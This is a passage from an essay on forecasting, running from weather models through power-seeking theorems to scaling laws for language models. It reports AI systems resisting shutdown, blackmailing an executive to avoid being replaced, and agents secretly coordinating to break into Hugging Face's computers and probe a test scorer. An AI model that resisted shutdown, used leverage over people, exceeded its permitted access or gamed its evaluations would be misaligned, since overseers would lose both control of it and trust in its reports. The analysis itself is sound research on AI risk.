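where K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_m²), and σ_f and σ_m are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. Suppose the forecast is 12 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer with a typical error of half a degree reads 14. Then K is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 13.6 °C. The casino's owner could have looked into the pond every week in the same way, although this alone would not have improved odds that he had to fix four weeks in advance.

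He would have needed records to improve those odds. Since at least the 1970s, meteorologists have compared old forecasts with what happened and used the differences to adjust new ones. If a model makes clear nights in a certain valley 2 degrees too warm on average, they subtract 2 degrees. They can correct probabilities in the same way. If it rained on 20 of the last 100 days for which the model gave a 10 per cent chance of rain, they should raise the next 10 per cent forecast to about 20 per cent. They don't need to find the fault in the equations to do this, unlike with the step-by-step corrections McMullin described.

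Frigg and his colleagues say that outside a thought experiment people usually can't tell when a model's probabilities are wrong, but they allow exceptions for systems that keep returning to similar states. The weather roughly does this, and there are decades of records. Smith had made the opposite point about weather in 2009, when he and Renate Hagedorn used an imaginary casino game called weather roulette to communicate the value of probabilistic forecasts.

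None of this can be done for a forecast of London's climate in 2080. Nobody can check seventy-year forecasts against the results every day, and corrections that work in today's climate may not work in a warmer one.

### Forecasts without equations

Since 2022, computer scientists have built models that learn to forecast from past weather without being given the equations of motion. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a well-known example. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Its developers trained it to reduce the average squared error of its predictions on weather from 1979 to 2017. They reported that it beat the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

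GraphCast makes a single forecast, while GenCast, a later model from the same company, produces an ensemble of forecasts. Its developers reported in *Nature* that it beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. Developers ran these tests on their own systems, using past weather, but ECMWF has since adopted the method. It began running a learned model alongside its physical one in February 2025 and a learned ensemble that July. It reported that the learned model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

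This is strong evidence that a forecaster can predict a system without stating its laws, but weaker evidence that she can do without theory. The developers trained GraphCast on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining readings from thermometers and satellites, which leave large gaps, with a physical model. ECMWF's learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physical model helps to produce. A group led by Anna Allen showed in 2025 that a learned model called Aardvark could start from raw observations, but the group had also used ERA5 to train it.

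Researchers have also tested whether the learned models respond to changes as the atmosphere does, with mixed results. Hakim and Masanam (2024) disturbed the starting state of one of them, Pangu-Weather, in ways that physical theory covers, such as by adding a heat source in the tropics, and it responded realistically. Selz and Craig (2023) made extremely small changes to the starting state and found that they grew much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. Such changes grow very fast at first in the real atmosphere and in detailed physical models. A model can therefore forecast tomorrow's weather well and still be a poor guide to how predictable the weather is.

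### Storms that are missing from the record

A learned model might also fail when the weather does something that it never did in the training data. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had all but the periods with tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. They then used each version to forecast category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

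All versions of the model forecast the world's general weather about equally well. But the version that had seen only weak cyclones could not forecast strong ones accurately, and users could not have known this from its good average score. Versions that had seen strong cyclones in one ocean but not another had some success forecasting them in the second. The model could apparently apply what it had learned to new places much better than to stronger cyclones.

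*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several learned models with ECMWF's physical model on actual record-breaking weather. The physical model made smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to forecast temperatures too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more.

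A believer in capacities or in universal laws could cite this as evidence that theory matters. Air that is hotter than ever before still expands, rises and conserves energy, and the physical model includes equations for all of this. That explanation seems fair to me, although meteorologists also adjusted parts of the physical model, such as its treatment of clouds, to fit past weather. The result is also about particular models and may not hold for others. Developers can add simulated storms to the training data, but if they simulate them with a physical model, the missing cases still come from theory.

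### Quantities that survive a small error

Some forecasts are safe because almost any rule for the system would lead to them. In the pond, the density can never exceed 1, whichever of the two rules is true. Frigg and his colleagues call this trivial, but limits of this kind can be useful. An engineer who knows how much water is behind a dam knows the most water that could flood the valley if it failed, even if she can't model the flood.

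A nearly correct model can also give nearly correct long-run frequencies. When Frigg and his colleagues ran the pond example for 16 and 32 weeks, the probabilities from the model and from the true rule became similar again. Under the logistic map, the density is above 0.9 in about 20 per cent of weeks in the long run. The forecaster could probably expect a crowded pond about that often, although he couldn't say in which weeks. Frigg and his colleagues warn that other pairs of similar rules may have quite different long-run frequencies. The climate doesn't even have fixed long-run frequencies at present, because people keep adding greenhouse gases to the air.

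But an average can be predictable even while it changes, if something simple drives the change. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with what happened later, and 14 did when they adjusted for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Some of the early models were extremely crude, but they represented fairly well how much heat the Earth gains and loses, which mostly determines the global average. Rainfall in one county also depends on shifts in the winds, so these results give much less support to a forecast of it.

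A nearly correct model's forecasts of details are reasonably reliable for a short time, and people can find out how long only by checking them against results. Its estimates of the probability of rare events are the least reliable, since a small absolute error can make them several times too low, and it takes years of records to discover the mistake. If a forecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance each day and the true chance is 2 per cent, she will expect it about four times a year, when the true average is about seven. A single year's count would often not be enough to show which figure was right.

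A daily weather forecast for one town can be checked 365 times a year. An economist forecasting how minimum wage rises affect jobs there gets only one result a year if the wage rises annually. Even with results from similar towns, she will not soon have the kind of record that meteorologists use to correct a model whose faults they can't find. She therefore has good reason to make a less exact forecast, such as that the town will lose less than 2% of its jobs.

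## Theorems about ideal agents and the behaviour of deployed AI systems

Some AI researchers have made an even less exact forecast, that a sufficiently capable AI system will keep itself running and gain power, almost whatever its goals are. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. A system can do little for its goals once it is switched off, while money, computers and freedom of action help with nearly any goal. Bostrom called this idea *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means.

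*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) turned part of this argument into a theorem. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy does better. No real AI system has an optimal policy for everything it might face, but people have used the theorem to support forecasts about real systems.

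### An off switch and three rooms

Suppose a robot must either switch itself off for good or go through a door and then settle for ever in the kitchen, the library or the garden. A *reward function* assigns a number to each of these four end states, and an optimal robot ends up in the state with the highest number.

We don't know the robot's reward function, so suppose we draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each end state then has a 1/4 probability of being the best. Going through the door is optimal if one of the three rooms behind it is the best, which has a probability of 3/4. With 99 rooms behind the door, the probability would be 99/100.

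Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could expect to do from a given state if it might have any of a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from s onwards, and E means the average over reward functions. The agent discounts each later step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns a total over many steps into a kind of average. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it has switched itself off. Just inside the door it is 3/4, because the highest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average.

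The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be independent. For example, if the rewards are 10 for switching off, 5 for the kitchen, 3 for the library and 0 for the garden, there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the end states, and 18 of them give the 10 to a state other than switching off. More generally, suppose that the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, perhaps with the states relabelled, and that the agent can't reach any of those states in some other way. Then at least as many reassignments make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. This is true for any starting reward function or distribution of reward functions.

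In a related result, agents that maximise only their long-run average reward tend to avoid any single state they can never leave. Programmers often represent shutdown as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player round a maze, most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost.

"Tend to" refers to how many reward functions lead to a behaviour. The robot that gets 10 for switching off will switch itself off, whatever it would do under the other 23 ways of assigning its rewards.

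### What a forecast about one system needs

We need several bridging assumptions to use the theorem to predict what GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, will do when its operators try to shut it down.

She has to assume that the model acts on goals that stay the same long enough to guide its plans. A language model gets a new task from each user, and it isn't obvious that it has lasting goals behind those tasks. Bostrom argued that a rational agent will protect its goals from change, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality, which means taking the means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its ends.

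She also has to assume that the model is close enough to optimal. Otherwise she faces the Humean dilemma, since a law about optimal agents is false if it covers real agents and has no instances if it covers only ideal ones. Some departures from optimality matter more than others. If the robot makes its best choice 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, it goes through the door with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.7, close to the optimal robot's 0.75, but if it has never learned to open doors, the probability is zero.

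The hardest assumption to defend is that the share of possible goals favouring an action reflects how likely training is to produce such a goal. Suppose a company trains 100 robots and 95 of them come to value switching off on request above everything else. Only five will go through the door, however many rooms are behind it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but think it may be hard to avoid bad incentives.

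Finally, she has to describe the choice in the right way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the robot can settle in any of five dreams instead of a single off state, the chance that a room is best falls from 3/4 to 3/8, but nobody would feel much safer. Thorstad accepts that a sensible robot would value the dreams about equally because they are nearly the same, but then it is unclear why we should count states at all.

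A defender could answer that real goals are more often about kitchens and gardens than about which sheep to count. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. It calls a decision-maker *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and that the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders and survival is best in the other four, so twice as many settings favour survival.

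The same reasoning covers much cruder decision-makers. One example is a program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Another picks an outcome at random, so it survives two times in three. The result fails only for a program that heads for the ghost whatever its settings. The theorem is therefore very general, but this also means a system can "tend to seek power" in the theorem's sense without trying to do anything.

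Turner and Tadepalli connect the theorem with *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, by discussing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with traps and treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasure elsewhere could not redirect it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more widely and is probably easy to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. They predict that advanced reinforcement learning will, for most settings of the reward function, produce systems that tend to seek power.

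This is more useful to a forecaster, because it explains why weak systems are harmless and gives her something to watch for as they improve. But developers choose the settings, and a count of all possible settings doesn't show which ones they will choose. Turner and Tadepalli call part of their argument speculation and say it would not be worrying if a system shared human interests.

Turner has become more cautious about the earlier theorem. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about the properties people want from a very powerful AI. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for AI safety work and says the later paper, unlike the first, might apply to realistic systems. He and Tadepalli also warn in a footnote to the later paper that reward changes a network during training but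 need not become the trained network's goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner argued against inferring danger from the number of dangerous goals a system might have.

### What follows from counting goals

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case against such inferences in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that trained systems will probably deceive their trainers because so many possible goals would give them a reason to. They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has been trained to recognise handwritten digits and we show it ten new ones. There are ten billion ways to label them and only one is entirely right, so by counting, the network would have a one in ten billion chance of getting them all right. Good networks usually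 label all ten correctly.

Belrose and Pope's opponents reply that nobody should count all the possibilities equally, because training favours some of them, perhaps the simpler ones, and deceptive systems might be common among those. The reply is reasonable, but it replaces the count with a claim about how training works, and that claim needs its own evidence. Belrose and Pope's example also doesn't show that trained systems will have good goals.

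In an online exchange about the theorems, one participant objected that they concern the whole range of agents someone might select, and so don't imply that any particular agent will probably seek power. Elstner agreed about Turner's own results, but thought work by Victoria Krakovna came closer to showing that a particular agent would. In 2023 she and Janos Kramar counted only goals that fit the rewards a system received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a system that had learned one of these goals would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The restriction is sensible, but they still had to assume how training selects from the remaining goals.

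Thorstad mainly objects that people move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who concludes that AI systems will disempower humanity must show that those systems would want power enough to accept that result. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy all their rivals.

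In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's idea by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He finds that a rational agent would still be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but denies that disempowering people would necessarily do that. An agent that got rid of people would, for example, lose some options that involve dealing with them.

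Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. A medical degree and a law degree, for instance, give power over different things. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that could realistically gain nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal.

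Joe Carlsmith, who has written the most detailed defence of the worry, doesn't rest it on a theorem. His 2021 report concerns highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works. He divided the argument into six claims and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
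| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones with safe goals is much harder than building ones that only look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives about 5 per cent, and he later raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third and fourth claims. His method makes it easy to see which claim a critic disputes. Someone who agrees with Thorstad, for example, might lower the fourth figure to 10 per cent, which would bring the result below 1 per cent. But the figures are Carlsmith's own judgements, not the output of a model.

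### Shutdown and blackmail tests

In 2025 researchers began to publish tests of whether language models would resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a California nonprofit, gave models easy mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, they received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked it to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

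Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models might simply be confused, because the instructions asked them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models and versions of the instructions. Clearer wording usually reduced the resistance but did not always end it, and in some conditions models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs.

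Ambiguity probably explains much of the original result. That counts against the idea that o3 had a general drive to survive, and it shows that a count of goals matters little when a sentence in the instructions can change the goal. The result is still relevant to instrumental convergence, because a system that blocks a shutdown to finish its task is doing what Omohundro and Bostrom described.

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published another test, in which it gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of an invented firm. In one scenario, the model had the goal of promoting American industry. It then read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80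 per cent. Models almost never did so when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to protect their goal, so these rates can't be used to predict how often a model will blackmail people in ordinary offices. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55 per cent) than when it wrote that it was being tested (6.5 per cent).

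An earlier version of the test is harder for the theory to explain. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that its more capable replacement shared its values. An agent that wanted to survive only for the sake of its goals should have welcomed the replacement. Perhaps the model did not treat the emails as true, or had learned the behaviour from stories about threatened machines. Either way, the rate alone is not good evidence that the model was reasoning about means and ends.

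### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main model in what followed was an unreleased one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

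Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and the agents given these tasks were looking for a way to pass anyway. Stealing answers seemed less important, since many agents were already confident that their task had no proper solution.

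Much of this fits instrumental convergence. Hundreds of agents with different tasks tried to gain access, tools and allies, because these would help with all the tasks. One agent, which had given hundreds of assignments to others, hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection. An agent that wanted access only as a means to an end would behave this way, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards and it may just have used up its budget.

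Other details fit less well. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. A theorem about a single agent keeping its own options open would not lead us to expect this. The behaviour makes more sense for the agents that already thought they could not pass, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents.

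The incident weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good moral reasons. He thinks this kind of understanding makes a capable system less likely to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. But the agents in July recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for some hours quickly joined in. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* discuss a passage reporting that at least one agent refused after judging another agent's actions malicious. Thorstad could fairly reply that breaking into a company is very far from disempowering humanity.

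Wijk and colleagues had so much material to analyse that they had to rely heavily on AI systems, which were often unreliable. They also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so their report can't show whether training selects goals in anything like the way the theorem counts them.

### Whether the theory predicted these events

Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that once reinforcement learning was good enough, trained agents would tend to seek power in the real world. They named no system, date or rate, so there was no definite forecast for the attack on Hugging Face to match or contradict. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra is an expert on these risks, so if she was surprised, the theory had probably not led her to expect this particular event, though she could have expected an event of this kind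 and still been surprised by its timing or size.

Northcott's ratio helps us judge how much the attack supports the theory. One hypothesis is that capable agents seek power because it serves most goals. A rival is that OpenAI's training had rewarded high scores so strongly that these agents would try almost anything to get one. If we thought beforehand that such an attack had a 5 per cent chance on the first hypothesis and a 4 per cent chance on the second, the ratio is only 1.25. Both hypotheses could also be true. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. That is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and explaining it doesn't require a theorem about most goals.

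The laboratory tests are slightly better evidence that the theory can predict behaviour, because their designers drew on it to create situations where it implied that models might resist shutdown, and some models did. But the theory did not predict the rates of resistance, which were 79 per cent without an instruction to allow shutdown and 7 per cent with one. Rates of zero would not have refuted it either, since its defenders could have said that the models were not yet capable enough.

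So people who relied on the theory predicted the kind of behaviour but not the particular events, though in hindsight the theory fits most of what happened. It works best as one of Alexandrova's open formulae: in some situation x, having a goal causes a system to gain access it was not given. The investigators' findings suggest some values for x, such as an impossible task, a lot of time and contact with other agents. Someone could test the first by properly isolating a set of agents, forecasting how impossible tasks will change their behaviour, and then giving such tasks to half of them.

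### Whether ideal agents belong to our world

The mathematical study of ideal agents is a field known as *agent foundations*. Researchers have argued for years on internet forums about whether the agents it studies are simplified versions of real AI systems or unrelated to them.

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but that might be a harmless idealisation if real systems came close. A more serious difference is that AIXI is separate from its environment, so it can't represent the possibility that something in the environment will destroy it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made this problem central to *Embedded Agency* (2018), in which they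 ask what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Small corrections to AIXI won't help a forecaster predict what a system will do about its off switch, because AIXI's equations can't represent the agent being switched off.

Turner's agents are closer to real systems in this respect, since shutdown is one of their possible states. Defenders of such work sometimes compare an optimal agent to a spherical cow. They say that if you want to know how a cow rolls downhill, it is better to start with a sphere and then ask which differences matter than to have no theory. A critic may answer that the sphere draws attention to the wrong things. In *Realism about rationality* (2018), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like an animal's evolutionary fitness, a useful idea with no simple formula, than like momentum, which physicists can define exactly.

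This argument can't be settled in general. An idealised model is a good starting point if correcting it leads to better predictions. Turner and Tadepalli corrected the theorem by dropping the assumption of optimality, but nobody has shown that the corrected version predicts how often any particular AI model resists shutdown.

A similar dispute concerns *principal–agent* models in economics. Suppose a homeowner, the principal, hires a builder, her agent, for a job that will cost him either £600 or £1,000, with equal probability. Only he can tell which. To be certain that he will accept, she must offer £1,000, so he makes £400 half the time, or £200 on average. Economists call this gain an *agency rent*.

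In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson questioned the fear that AI agents will gain ever more at people's expense as they get cleverer. He saw no sign in this literature that rents grow without limit when agents are much more intelligent than their principals. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the literature in 2020 and replied that few of its models consider such agents, and that the models usually assume someone can enforce the contract. These gaps are a good reason not to be reassured by the models, but they aren't evidence that the rents will be enormous. In the example, the builder's gain depends on the £400 that the homeowner can't observe, and making him cleverer doesn't change that gain unless he can do something the model leaves out, such as altering the contract. The homeowner would learn more about that risk from how he has treated previous customers than from the model.

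## Forecasting particular AI models from measured regularities and tests

AI developers forecast from track records too. Before training a large language model, they train a series of small ones, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the large one. Unlike the power-seeking theorem, the curve doesn't depend on assumptions about goals or rationality, and nobody has fully explained its shape. The developers expect the next model to continue the pattern, as the regularity view would suggest. This method has produced some very accurate forecasts about particular AI models, although mostly of their loss, a measure of error in predicting text that users never see.

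### A law for a model's loss

A language model is trained to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its *parameters*, to improve these predictions. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall *loss* is the average over many tokens. A model would have a loss of 1.94 if it always gave the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent.

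Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this equation to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is entirely predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

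L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The computing needed for training depends roughly on N times D, so a developer could use the same amount to train a model with four times as many parameters on a quarter of the text. The equation gives that model a loss of 1.98, which is worse than the smaller model's. Hoffmann and his colleagues tested this prediction by training the smaller model, Chinchilla. It predicted every part of a large, varied collection of text better than Gopher, an earlier model four times its size that had taken about as much computing to train.

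The advice was more reliable than the fitted constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same equation. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
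|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 trillion parameters, 200 trillion tokens | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, for Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same prediction for Chinchilla, but different predictions for much larger models and different ways to divide compute between model size and training text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter because two other methods in the 2022 paper gave roughly that ratio. A developer who relied on the paper's fitted equation alone would have trained too small a model on too much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the 2022 paper's practical guidance holds up well.

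### Forecasting the loss of one large model

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler curve, L = aC^b + c, where C is the computing used in training, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the curve.

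OpenAI had spent much of the project making its training methods behave the same way at every model size. Cartwright could call the resulting system a nomological machine, since the regularity held because engineers had built a system stable enough to produce it. Another developer could not have used OpenAI's curve to forecast its own model.

Marin, an open research project, provides a more recent example that outsiders can check. It trained a series of models called Delphi with a single recipe and published a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin Community's description of one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss and took 300 times less computing than the training run.

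Extending a curve so far still takes skill. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways to forecast the seven largest Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. Marin's forecast had an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.149 for the standard Chinchilla equation. A program that learned to correct the Chinchilla equation's errors had an average error of only 0.009, though its error on the largest run was 0.032. Marin's result is more impressive than the program's because Marin made its forecast before anyone knew the results.

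*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such curves. Many curves can fit the same results but give different forecasts, which is the problem of induction in a practical form. Mlodozeniec and Frei took results from four series of models and looked for versions of the Chinchilla equation that matched the small models at least as well as the version the usual method returns. Estimates from these versions of how much computing a much larger model would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. This was partly because the usual method doesn't always find the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

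The result is compatible with Marin's success because loss falls slowly as computing increases. With the 2024 constants, using 14 times as much computing as Chinchilla, split evenly between more parameters and more text, would lower the loss only from 1.97 to 1.92. A forecaster could therefore be nearly right about the loss and still be very wrong about how much computing is needed to reach it.

### From loss to abilities

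People mostly want to know whether a language model can solve a problem or write a program, and these abilities may improve suddenly even when the model's loss improves smoothly. If a problem takes ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.1 per cent of such problems. At 80 per cent per step it will solve 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will solve 60 per cent. Someone who had tested only the weakest model might conclude that such models can't do the task at all.

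OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for problems in a test called HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its report shows a very accurate forecast for one group, based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It describes the other forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On another task, smaller models had got worse as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

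To find out how common such failures are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. The results also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved steadily while another group's improved and then got worse, though both had trained on some of the same text. Among other differences, the two groups used versions of the test with different numbers of answer choices.

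Other researchers are more optimistic. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports evidence that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training text stays the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models that were trained in different ways but reached the same loss did equally well on average across a set of tasks. But the paper's forecasts covered models with at most 600 million parameters, and average performance can change smoothly even when performance on individual tasks does not. Lourie and his colleagues found that irregular trends were common even when the training text did not change, though they accept that better methods may solve the problem.

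One such method, from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), is to help the small models, for example by showing them part of a worked solution before they answer. Suppose a model's accuracy is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is −5 for a small model, and a hint adds 4 to x. The small model solves 0.7 per cent of the problems without the hint, which is too few to reveal a trend, but 27 per cent with it. If a model with ten times the computing solves 57 per cent with the same hint, its x is 1.3 higher. If two more tenfold increases add 1.3 each, a model with 1,000 times the original computing should solve 25 per cent without a hint.

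The researchers fitted a slightly more complicated equation to small Delphi models and used it to forecast how the largest would do on a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model solved 25.9 per cent. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of that, while the forecast from a standard curve was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is the best result so far for tasks that small models can't do, but the researchers forecast models that already existed and chose the form of their equation after looking at results from the same families. Forecasts published before training would be a harder test.

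### How far back a trend should go

Researchers can also forecast abilities by tracking them over time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In a table published in January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 273 days later.

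A forecaster who knew only the first figure and an estimate that horizons double every d days should expect Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 60 × 2^(273/d) minutes. Her answer depends heavily on the period she uses to estimate d.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time (days) | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 (about seven months) | 150 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 250 |
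| Since 2024 | 89 | 500 |

The long trend gives less than half the horizon that METR measured, and the shortest gives more than one and a half times the measured horizon. This comparison does not test the faster trends, because METR included Opus 4.5 when it estimated them. The measurements are also uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction would lower Opus 4.5's figure to 256 minutes, very close to the middle forecast.

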